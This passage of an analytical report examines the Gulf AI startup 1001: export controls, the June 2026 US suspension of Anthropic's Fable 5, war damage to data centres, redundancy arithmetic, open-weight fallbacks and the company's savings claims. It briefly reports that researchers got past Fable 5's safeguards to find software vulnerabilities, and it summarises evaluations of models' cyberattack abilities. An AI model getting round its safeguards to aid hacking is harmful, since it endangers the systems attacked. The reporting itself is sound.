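| Oman | Two chip designs; plans for chip testing and silicon production | Foreign investors, who may own their companies outright in free zones |

Some of the region's leaders are more ambitious than Abu-Ghazaleh. Abigael (2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*) reported from a Dubai conference in October that Peng Xiao, the head of G42, sees a chance for the UAE to export intelligence instead of energy. Tareq Amin of Humain told Martin (2026, *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*) that Saudi Arabia plans to become a global leader in AI. 1001's approach is closer to managed interdependence. It could accept foreign models and chips and concentrate on applications,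 where the Gulf has ports, airports and experienced staff to learn from.

Some of the Gulf's computing capacity is meant for foreign customers. In October 2026 Humain, which the PIF owns, expanded its plans with Nvidia to 84 megawatts of computing. An unnamed American customer is due to get 50 of those megawatts, or about 60%, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Local computing also has environmental drawbacks. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 AI chips in the UAE could use 34 million litres of water a year with evaporative cooling, and would emit about 23 times as much carbon dioxide as the same cluster in Sweden. Immersion cooling would cut the water use by 98%.

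Soliman argues that the United States can benefit from the Gulf's data centres without having to defend them as it once defended the region's energy infrastructure. Computing differs from oil because companies can build data centres in many places and move work between them, so losing one site does less lasting harm. But Soliman also describes advanced computing as scarce, since only a few firms and countries can make the best chips. Both points are correct, so the Gulf's control is limited. A Gulf state can build another data centre with its own money and energy, but it needs a foreign supplier for the advanced chips.

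That supplier needs permission from Washington. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) recounts that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain. Humain had announced the same day that it planned to buy 600,000, so the authorisation covered less than 6% of its plan. In July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, buy AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the official notice cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Soliman calls this kind of relationship "compute-for-alignment". It has worked well for the UAE, but a later administration could withdraw these permissions.

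American policy was already tightening by November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises a new rule that restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to three groups of countries. Saudi Arabia has long belonged to one of them, D:4. If it still does, and if the UAE has kept its exemption, the port in Jeddah faces a trade-off between servers in Saudi Arabia, which would give it more control over the system, and AI servers in Dubai, which would be easier to replace.

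The rule also requires data centres to get a licence before using advanced American chips they already own to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by using data centres in third countries. A Gulf company can therefore own its data centre, power supply and chips and still need US approval to serve some customers.

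## Whether a foreign power could switch the system off

1001 tells customers that local ownership and control stop outsiders from switching off their infrastructure. In June 2026 the United States ordered the American AI company Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the order demonstrated a risk of dependence that had until then been theoretical.

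### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and gave no details of the security concern.

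On 26 June the department exempted certain partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access to the model for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, the same day 1001 announced its Series A, but no known evidence connects the two events.

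Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, customers lost the service over a weakness that its competitors' products shared.

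The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other requires licences for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely was generally not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

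The two models have not needed a licence since 30 June, but the government could try to require one again. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 rule on advanced chips removed the export-control category for model weights. The June letter did not rely on that category, so its removal doesn't prevent another letter. Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access to new models, which may help settle objections before customers depend on a model.

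### A port that used Fable 5

If a port in Jeddah had been using 1001's software, with Fable 5 running the AI agent that reads planners' messages, the agent would have stopped working soon after the letter arrived at 12:21 a.m. on Saturday, Jeddah time. The solver could still have computed berth plans, but someone would have had to enter every crane breakdown by hand.

Renting the model through a data centre in the Gulf would not have helped. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. Anthropic's older models kept working, so if the port had already tested one and the agent could switch to it, the interruption might have lasted minutes instead of 18 days.

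Washington may be unlikely to cut off a Gulf port deliberately, because American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and the United States has been easing the UAE's access to chips. But the June directive would have stopped the port's agent even though it wasn't aimed at the Gulf. At first it made no exception for allies. American infrastructure operators were among the first to get exceptions later, and a port in Jeddah would probably have waited until the end.

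Woodward and Rogoyski compare the position of allied countries with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with Washington for decades. The comparison explains why Gulf governments might pay for independence even if they think a shutdown is unlikely. It is less useful for deciding how much a single port should pay, since a port can keep a second model ready for far less than the price of a satellite network.

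### Other ways to lose a system

Sanctions have already cut an infrastructure operator off from foreign software. Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns just under half of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended its email and other office services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, so a customer can lose service even when neither its own government nor its supplier's has sanctioned it. The suspension affected office software, not the refinery's controls, so it is more like losing 1001's planning layer than losing control of a port's cranes.

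If Nayara had run its email on its own servers, Microsoft could not have stopped it so easily. But installing software locally protects the customer only if the software works without the supplier's permission. Many programs regularly check with the supplier that the customer has a valid licence, and stop if they get no answer. A port could test 1001's software for this by disconnecting it from the internet for a month while keeping it connected to the port's own systems.

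An operator can also be exposed to a supplier's mistakes even when the system is installed locally. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them in customers' own offices and airports, and grounded flights around the world. A port could avoid most of this risk by testing each update on one machine first, though it would get urgent security fixes a little later.

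Suppliers also go bankrupt. Builder.ai, a London startup that used AI to build apps for other businesses, entered insolvency in May 2025 although its investors included Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Sanabil's stake in 1001 therefore does not guarantee that the company will survive.

The table assumes that the port keeps the software and models on its own servers, and that its own staff can run them.

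| Failure | Does local control prevent it? | What else the port needs |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company withdraws a model | Yes, if the port runs its own copy | A second model, already tested |
| A government blocks new chips | No, but existing chips keep working | Spare servers |
| A government or supplier blocks updates | No, but the old version keeps working | Staff who can fix security flaws |
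| An outside cloud service breaks down | Yes, but the port's own servers can also fail | A second site |
| A supplier sends a faulty update | No | A trial on one machine, and a way back to the old version |
| The supplier collapses | Partly | Source code, legal rights and trained people |
| Someone attacks the building | No | A copy of the system far away |

Local control is most useful against the withdrawal of a service. If chips or updates are blocked, it only delays the harm, and the delay is shorter for updates because old software becomes riskier with every flaw that attackers discover. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that frontier AI systems may now be finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations can repair them, so a port cut off from updates may become unsafe sooner than it would have a few years ago.

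### War damage to data centres in the Gulf

Gulf operators faced the last failure in the table three months before the June directive. On 1 March 2026, the day after the Iran war began, drones struck two UAE data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. W.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that Amazon at first said "objects" had caused "fire and sparks" at one UAE site. Amazon confirmed the drone strikes the following day. It reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

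The strikes also disabled two of the three AWS availability zones in the UAE at once. These zones are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Customers that had copied their systems to a second zone in the UAE could still lose both copies. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how this broke recovery plans that relied on several zones and caused widespread failures in computing, storage and database services.

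Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported during a later truce that Amazon's UAE and Bahrain regions had been hit several times and would need months of repairs. Amazon again asked customers to move to other locations after a further disruption in Bahrain, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

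A port with strict data localisation would find that advice hard to follow, because it can't simply restart the system in Europe. It could keep an encrypted backup abroad and hold the keys at home, which would protect the records from bombs and foreign staff. But software abroad can't plan berths from encrypted records, so the port would have to release the keys before the backup could take over, and it should decide in advance who may do that.

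One argument for local ownership is that it might make a data centre less attractive to attack. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes the strikes as Iranian retaliation against US-operated data centres, so a Saudi-owned building without an American tenant might have been a less likely target. But Iran attacked many other kinds of target in the same war, and an enemy may want to hit a major port regardless of who owns the server room inside it.

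### Sovereignty and resilience

In a July interview with Asharq Al-Awsat, Abu-Ghazaleh, the founder, distinguished two risks. The first is foreign control, which sovereignty addresses by keeping data, models and infrastructure under national jurisdiction. The second is dependence on any single component, site or supplier, even a domestic one. Addressing it requires resilience, the ability to keep working when one of them fails. "Local control without redundancy and alternatives is fragile," he said, and redundancy without control leaves the operator exposed.

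The events of 2026 support the case for having both redundancy and control. A customer that used Fable 5 through several clouds lost the model on all of them at once because it had no control over the model. A port with its only server in its own basement would have had that control, but would have lost the system if a drone had hit the building.

Abu-Ghazaleh proposes software that works with different models and suppliers, runs both in the cloud and on the customer's premises, and consists of separate parts so that one failure doesn't stop the rest. This is sound engineering, though 1001 has not published evidence that its product works this way. To support a second model, the port also has to check that the model interprets its planners' messages correctly, and repeat the check whenever either model changes.

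The remedy also leaves out 1001, which is itself a supplier. A port applying the founder's principle consistently would ask 1001 to make itself easier to replace, which is against the company's commercial interest.

### Two sites and a shared supplier

A simple calculation shows why hidden dependencies matter so much. Suppose a port runs the planning software at two sites, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, both are down together 1% of 1% of the time:

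0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

That is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose both sites need the same outside supplier, such as a company that provides the language model, and its service fails 0.5% of the time. The system is down whenever the supplier fails, and also when the supplier is working but both sites are down. If s is the supplier's failure rate and p is each site's, the total is:

s + (1 − s) × p² = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51%

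The shared supplier raises the outage from 53 minutes to about 45 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Share of time down | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1% | 88 |
| Two independent sites | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two sites that share a supplier | 0.51% | 45 |
| Three sites that share a supplier | 0.50% | 44 |
| Two sites and two independent suppliers, either of which is enough | 0.0125% | 1.1 |

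Adding a third site saves less than an hour a year, while adding a second supplier saves almost 44 hours. A port that can afford only one should choose the second supplier.

The 0.5% figure is invented but plausible. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, and one withdrawal of that length every ten years comes to 0.49% of the time, before counting ordinary breakdowns. The effect on a port would depend on what it used the model for. If the software needed the model only to read messages, the solver would still work, but staff would have to type in the information from those messages for 18 days.

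The calculation's assumption that the sites fail independently is weaker. Suppose that when one site is down, there is a 20% chance that the other is down too, because they share a power line or are within range of the same drones. Both would then be down 0.2% of the time, or 17.5 hours a year, which is 20 times as long as before. The UAE's availability zones were meant to fail independently, which held for fires and power cuts but not for war.

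An average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A site that is down 1% of the time might lose about 15 minutes a day, or it might lose three months once every 25 years. Planners can assign berths by hand for 15 minutes without much trouble, but doing so for three months could leave a long queue of ships.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is the most practical backup, because the port can keep running its own copy. Open-weight models are still behind closed ones, but the gap is now small for a port's purposes.

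The best public comparison comes from hacking tests by the British and American governments, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The tests included Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

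By September the gap had narrowed further. An American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Turning "crane 4 is out until six" into a constraint is much easier than building such tools, so a far smaller model would probably be good enough. The port should still test it on its own staff's messages, in both Arabic and English.

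A small model has the practical advantage of needing fewer chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes up only half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than many servers with eight AI chips have. A port that insisted on the most capable open-weight model would avoid depending on an American model company, but it would need more American chips.

Reliability is another concern. Moonshot warns in Kimi K3's release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when something is ambiguous. If a planner says a crane is out of service "until six", meaning morning, and the model assumes evening, the solver will leave a working crane idle for 12 hours. The software around the model should make it ask which is meant, whichever country the model comes from.

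Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the House report concludes that the United States has no competitive alternative at the price customers want. The report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Running a model locally removes part of this risk. The downloaded weights are a file of numbers and can't transmit data by themselves, but an AI agent that uses them can if it has an internet connection. A port could keep the agent on an isolated network to stop it from sending data out, but this would not reveal a subtly wrong constraint.

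American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models were still proposals at the end of 2026. The House report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban, but a mixture of limits on government purchases, technical defences and support for American models. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wanted Congress to protect access to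 open-weight models, partly because they lower costs.

None of these proposals directly governs a port in Jeddah or Abu Dhabi, but American policy could still affect one through the chips it buys. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the UAE has already accepted limits on technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. If Washington sold chips only to buyers that didn't use Chinese models, a Gulf port might have to choose between keeping a Chinese model as its fallback and buying new servers. The proposals could also affect 1001's plans to sell abroad, because a product built around a Chinese model would be hard to sell to American ports if Congress adopted the House recommendation.

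China could also restrict the supply. The House report says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. AsiaOne reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, but that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. If the final version keeps that exemption, a port could keep using the models it has, but future models might never become public.

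A government can forbid its own companies and contractors to use an open-source AI model, and it can press allies to do the same. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, therefore goes too far when it argues that one attraction of open-source AI is that no country can suddenly ban its use. But a government can't disable a copy that someone else already has, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and the computers to run them, and not to assume that they can download a model when they need it.

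They estimate that a country would spend between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic infrastructure to run such models for government and critical services. Most single ports could not afford that, but a Gulf state could build it once for all its ports and airports. The service would protect them from a decision in Washington or Beijing to cut them off. But they would all depend on it, and if it were down 0.5% of the time, every port and airport without its own backup model would lose its AI agents during the same 44 hours a year.

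## What the claims of savings and speed rest on

A port that pays for spare servers, a second model and trained staff will want to know what it gains from the planning software. 1001 and its founder have given five relevant figures, none accompanied by published results from a customer.

| Claim | Who made it, and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency costs Gulf industries over $10 billion a year | 1001, October 2025 | The company's own estimate, with no method |
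| AI could add $150 billion to GCC economies, about 9% of GDP | 1001, citing McKinsey, June 2026 | A McKinsey calculation from July 2022 |
| One use case can produce over $100 million of value in its first year | Abu-Ghazaleh, July 2026 | The founder's word, with no client or method |
| A first use case takes about 16 weeks and later ones about four | Abu-Ghazaleh, July 2026 | The founder's word, with no client or method |
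| "Ninety-five percent of AI never reaches production" | Abu-Ghazaleh, July 2026 | No source given, but probably a 2025 report on generative AI |

### The two market estimates

The $10 billion figure has appeared in two versions. In the October 2025 release on Wamda, 1001 said inefficiency in Gulf sectors such as transport, construction and energy cost more than $10 billion a year, and that it aimed to reduce that cost. The figure could mean all the waste in those sectors, of which software might recover a small part. A few weeks later, Wendel reported that 1001 estimated it could reduce inefficiencies worth over $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar alone, which sounds more like the amount the software could save. If software can recover 5% of the waste, the first version implies savings of $500 million a year, a twentieth of what the second seems to imply.

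The $10 billion figure is plausible because the six GCC economies together produce more than $2 trillion a year, so it is less than 0.5% of their output. But it only describes the size of the problem and isn't evidence of how well 1001 solves it.

In June 2026 the company replaced it with a larger number from the consulting firm McKinsey. The $150 billion comes from McKinsey's *The potential value of AI*, an article of July 2022, which reached it in three steps:

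1. Identify the uses of AI that matter in each sector, such as predicting when machines need maintenance.
2. Use benchmarks to estimate how much those uses raise an average company's operating profit.
3. Apply that increase to every company in the sector, convert it into a share of GDP, and add up the sectors.

In McKinsey's example, AI raises manufacturing profit by 10%. Profit makes up half of the sector's contribution to GDP, so that contribution rises by 5%. The method assumes that all companies do as well as the benchmark, and its three steps don't deduct the cost of the AI. McKinsey called the result a potential value and set no date for reaching it.

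In the June release on Wamda, 1001 added that critical infrastructure is "among the highest-value opportunities". McKinsey's article did not use that category. It found the largest effects in manufacturing (15% of the sector's GDP) and the public sector (12%), and significant value in oil and gas because of the industry's size. 1001 sells to manufacturers and energy companies, so its addition is partly defensible. But the $150 billion also includes uses such as catching tax evasion and personalising public services, which are unrelated to berths or gates.

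The 9% comes from McKinsey's *The state of AI in GCC countries* (2023). If $150 billion is 9% of the region's combined GDP, that GDP is about $1.67 trillion. The region's output has since grown, so $150 billion would now be at most 7.5%. The estimate also predates ChatGPT. McKinsey's *The state of gen AI in the Middle East’s GCC countries* (2024) put the value of generative AI at a further $21 billion to $35 billion a year. The older estimate therefore leaves out language models but covers forecasting and optimisation, which are probably closer to 1001's core product.

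Gulf companies have captured little of this potential so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in GCC countries*, which repeated an earlier regional survey in late 2025, reports that 84% of organisations used AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Only 31% had begun to scale it up or had fully deployed it, and 11% were scaling it and could attribute at least 5% of their earnings to it. The sample was small. It included 108 organisations that use AI, which implies about 130 in all, so the 11% are about 14 organisations. Their executives estimated the earnings themselves.

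### A million minutes at Dubai's airport

The claim of $100 million from one use case is the boldest of the five. Asharq Al-Awsat paraphrased Abu-Ghazaleh instead of quoting him, and wrote that a use case is "capable of" producing that much, which could mean a result already achieved or one he hopes for. At his price of $100 for each minute of delay at Dubai's airport, $100 million roughly equals a million minutes saved in a year.

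Dubai International handled 454,800 flight movements in 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office:

1,000,000 ÷ 454,800 ≈ 2.2 minutes per movement

A movement is a landing or a take-off, so the airport handled about 227,400 aircraft visits, and the software would have to save an average of 4.4 minutes per visit. Delayed flights would need a larger saving, because the average includes every flight already running on time.

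If the average aircraft leaves 15 minutes late, the year's delays total about 3.4 million minutes, and the software would have to remove 29% of them to save $100 million. In the simulations of Saqr Port, optimisation cut costs by 7% to 19%. Cutting Dubai's delays by the same percentages would save 240,000 to 650,000 minutes, worth $24 million to $65 million. Assigning berths is a different problem from assigning gates, so this is only a guide, but it makes $100 million look ambitious even at one of the world's busiest airports. A better gate plan also cannot prevent delays caused by bad weather, crowded airspace or late departures from other cities.

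The target is harder to reach at airports with fewer flights. At an airport with 100,000 movements a year, the software would have to save 20 minutes on every visit. Dubai has also been quieter since the war began. If its flights fell by 31%, as traffic did, the saving needed there would rise to 6.4 minutes.

The price per minute matters just as much. Abu-Ghazaleh gave no source for it, though it is close to the average cost of running a US airliner published by the trade group Airlines for America. Dubai's flights carried an average of 214 passengers in 2025, so a minute there may well cost more. At $200 a minute, the software would need to save only half as much time for the same savings. But most of the savings would go to the airlines, so an airport that bought the software would have to recover the cost from them or accept a small share of the benefit.

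The founder's claim is most believable in energy, though he usually illustrates the product with ships and aircraft. At $4,000 for each hour a ship waits, a port would have to cut 25,000 hours of waiting to save $100 million a year. The best result in the Saqr simulations was a saving of 4.4 hours per ship, so the port would need about 5,700 ships a year, or 16 a day, and would have to be congested all year. For refineries, an industry expert told McKinsey in 2023 that machine learning was saving up to $1 a barrel by optimising the whole process. At that rate, a refinery that processes 274,000 barrels a day would save $100 million a year, and several in the Gulf are larger.

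### What comparable systems have saved

Few operators publish measured results from software like 1001's. The gains reported for Saqr and Tianjin came from simulations, and the accounts from Qingdao cover planning speed but not savings.

One of the best-documented cases is outside the Gulf, at the American parcel company UPS, whose ORION program plans the order of drivers' deliveries. UPS estimated that ORION would save $300 million to $400 million a year once about 55,000 routes used it, so a single use of optimisation can be worth well over $100 million. But the savings came to only about $20 to $30 per route per working day, and no Gulf airport or port repeats one decision on anything like the scale of UPS's routes. UPS also spent roughly a decade developing and testing the program before the full rollout.

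The effect of the software can be difficult to isolate. Saudi Aramco, for example, says its Fourth Industrial Revolution Center has halved emissions from flaring, the burning of waste gas, since 2010 by using data and AI to monitor equipment and prevent problems. But the company also changed equipment and working practices over that period, so some of the improvement probably has other causes.

The same problem would affect any figure from 1001. An airport that installed the software in 2025 and compared 2026 with the year before would mostly be measuring the effects of the war. A fairer test is to follow the software's plans in randomly chosen weeks and the staff's plans in the others, then compare the delays. That works for decisions about berths, gates and fuel trucks, which are made anew each week. The customer should also agree with 1001 on what counts as value before the test starts,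 because extra capacity, lower costs and time saved by other companies are not interchangeable.

### Sixteen weeks, then four

According to Abu-Ghazaleh, a client's first use case takes about 16 weeks because the engineers have to connect the client's systems and build the live model. Later ones can use the same model and take about four weeks, so the groundwork takes roughly 12. At that rate, three use cases would take 24 weeks, instead of 48 if each started from nothing, and ten would take about one year instead of about three years.

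This is plausible when the use cases overlap. A model built to assign berths already covers ships, cranes and arrival times, so engineers have less to connect when they add a tool for scheduling crane crews. But if the next use case is customs inspections, and they have never connected the customs system, they have to repeat much of the groundwork.

1001 was about 11 months old when the founder gave these numbers, so they can reflect only a handful of projects, if any. The best outside comparison is a report on generative AI in business, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). *The GenAI Divide* reports that the fastest mid-sized companies took an average of 90 days to go from a pilot to full use, while companies with over $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer. Sixteen weeks, or 112 days, would be quick for a large port or airline.

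The founder also didn't say what marks the end of the 16 or four weeks. It could be a working screen or a system that staff rely on every day. Four weeks may be enough for software that makes recommendations, but it is too short to justify letting the software act alone. A port that moves ten ships a day to new berths would make 280 such decisions in that time. Even if none contained a serious mistake, the port could be confident only that the true rate of serious mistakes was below about 1 in 93.

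### Where the 95% comes from

Abu-Ghazaleh gave no source for the claim that 95% of AI never reaches production, but it closely matches *The GenAI Divide*, which states that only 5% of custom enterprise AI tools reach production. NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and designs ways for AI agents to work together, published the report in July 2025. It draws on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of over 300 public AI projects.

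The 5% refers to tools built for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot, so they had nothing that could fail. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. Success required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool in daily use that broke even would not count.

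Wiblin estimates that the 5% represents only two or three of the 52 organisations. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business professor, who could find no support for NANDA's 95% figure and called on the project to publish its data or retract the report. Critics also note that NANDA develops the kind of agent technology that the report recommends. Challapally and colleagues describe their figures as only "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

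*Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) contrasts the report with one from Wharton two months later, in which 75% of enterprises reported a positive return on generative AI. The results can both be true, because a company may profit from giving its staff a chatbot while its custom tools stall, but neither supports a claim about all AI. Abu-Ghazaleh's underlying point, that many pilots never become part of daily operations, has better support in McKinsey's Gulf survey, where more than two-thirds of organisations had not moved beyond pilots.

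*The GenAI Divide* also gives only mixed support to a company like 1001. It found that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those built in-house, though it notes that the two groups of companies may differ in other ways. It also found that tools needing extensive customisation often stalled at the pilot stage, and it lists complex internal logic and optimisation based on a company's private rules among the struggling categories. Startups did better when they began with a small, narrow task and expanded. A single plan for berths, cranes, trucks and trains is much broader than that, though 1001's practice of choosing one problem first may reduce the risk.

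### Engineers in the client's office

1001 addresses stalled pilots by placing its own engineers with the client, a practice the American data company Palantir made famous. A supplier that only ships software might never hear that a planner is ignoring a screen. Engineers working with the client can find out why, correct the rule that caused the problem and release a new version the same week.

The drawback is cost. 1001 has not published its prices or staffing, but if a team of five costs $1.25 million a year in salaries, travel and housing, a first use case of 16 weeks would cost about $385,000 and each later one about $96,000. If the first took nine months, as in the large companies that Challapally and colleagues studied, it would cost over $900,000. The whole Series A would pay for 24 such teams for one year, with nothing left for offices, sales or product development.

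An ordinary software company can sell another copy at almost no extra cost, but 1001 needs more engineers for each new client unless the work becomes quicker. McKinsey's Gulf survey lists forward-deployed engineers among the new roles that few people are qualified to fill. Semafor described their placements with clients as temporary, so the economics depend on how soon the engineers can leave and how often they have to come back.

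The savings from a shared model are also mostly limited to one client. The model's value comes from the staff's local knowledge, most of which doesn't apply at the next port. The more general parts do transfer: the solver, the connections to widely used terminal software, the list of things a port contains, and the engineers' experience. If half of the 12 weeks of groundwork carries over, the first use case at a second port takes ten weeks instead of 16. An airline would benefit less from work done at a port, so 1001 gives up some of this advantage by selling to airlines, ports, energy companies and manufacturers at once.

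The promise of local control can further limit reuse. A client that owns its live model may forbid 1001 from using anything learned from it to help a competitor. A port in Jeddah, for example, has good reason to do so if 1001's next customer is a competing port in Dubai.

Embedding also gives the supplier a large say in what the client buys, because 1001's engineers study the operation before anyone settles on a use case. In TradeArabia's *Airports risk wasting tech investment without clear requirements, ACI warns* (2026), Luis Felipe Oliveira, former head of the global airports association ACI, cautions that airports may spend money on marginal improvements if they approach suppliers before setting clear requirements. An airport could let 1001's engineers look for problems but have its own finance staff choose the target and measure the result.

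### Competitors in the "green space"

Several companies were already working on applied AI in the Middle East when Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor that the field was "a bit of a green space", meaning it had few competitors.

Abu Dhabi's AD Ports Group, an obvious potential customer for 1001, announced its own AI system six days before 1001's Series A. TradeArabia's *AD Ports Group launches AI-powered intelligence headquarters* (2026) describes a group-wide platform with thousands of "digital workers" across 20 areas of work. That number indicates how widely the group intends to use AI but doesn't measure the benefits. The platform may not plan berths, but a port operator that has built its own group-wide system is less likely to want another company's platform running on top of it.

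Airports have other suppliers. In November 2025 Dubai Airports announced plans to use Assaia's software to speed up aircraft handling on the ground, according to MENA Tech. Airports in New York, Rome and Seattle already use it, so Assaia has the named customers that 1001 lacks. Abu Dhabi Airports signed an agreement with SITA, a long-established supplier of airport technology. The same month Palantir and Dubai Holding, a conglomerate owned by Dubai's ruler, announced a joint venture called Aither. Palantir combines data from separate systems into a model of an organisation and sends engineers to the client, which makes it the closest large rival to 1001. Scale AI, Abu-Ghazaleh's former employer, has had a five-year partnership with the Qatari government since 2024.

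Startups are also entering the market. *Airrived launches sovereign AI platform for governments* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a Dubai company that offers AI agents to critical infrastructure operators and can run them on isolated networks. The Riyadh startup 009 raised money in November 2026 for "agent twins", which model a client's procedures and test automation on past data before it goes live, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI startup 009 raises $1.4 million pre-seed* (2026).

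| Competitor | Offer | Overlap with 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| AD Ports Group | Its own AI platform for the group | A large potential customer may need less from outside |
| Palantir and Dubai Holding | A joint venture in the UAE | Similar approach, far more money and experience |
| Assaia | Faster aircraft turnarounds | One part of an airport's operation |
| SITA | Airport technology | Existing relationships with airports |
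| Airrived | AI agents under the customer's control | The same claim to sovereignty, but a more general product |
| 009 | A model of procedures, with AI agents | A similar idea, aimed more at paperwork than at ships or aircraft |

The founder's description is fair in a narrow sense. None of these companies has publicly shown one system that replans berths, cranes, trucks and trains together, and McKinsey's survey suggests that most Gulf organisations still have plenty to automate. But customers have plenty of suppliers to choose from, and 1001 will often have to persuade them that a single plan covering all operations is better than several good tools for separate jobs.

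### Selling outside the Gulf

1001's plan to sell abroad, possibly by mid-2027, depends on how much of its Gulf work it can reuse. If each new port needs 16 weeks of embedded engineering, 1001 will have to build teams in each country, and its Gulf experience will give it only a modest lead. If that engineering takes only a few weeks, the company can compete on price and speed.

1001 will also need to change its main selling point outside the Gulf. It tells Gulf customers not to rely on imported AI, but it would itself be a foreign supplier to a port in Rotterdam. It could install the software on the port's own servers and train local staff to run it, but it could not describe the product as built locally.

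A foreign buyer would also want evidence. One head of procurement told Challapally and colleagues that their company would rather wait for an existing supplier to add AI than switch to an unknown one. Measurements of delays before and after a named Gulf port or airport adopted 1001's system would help more with such a buyer than any of the five figures 1001 has used so far.
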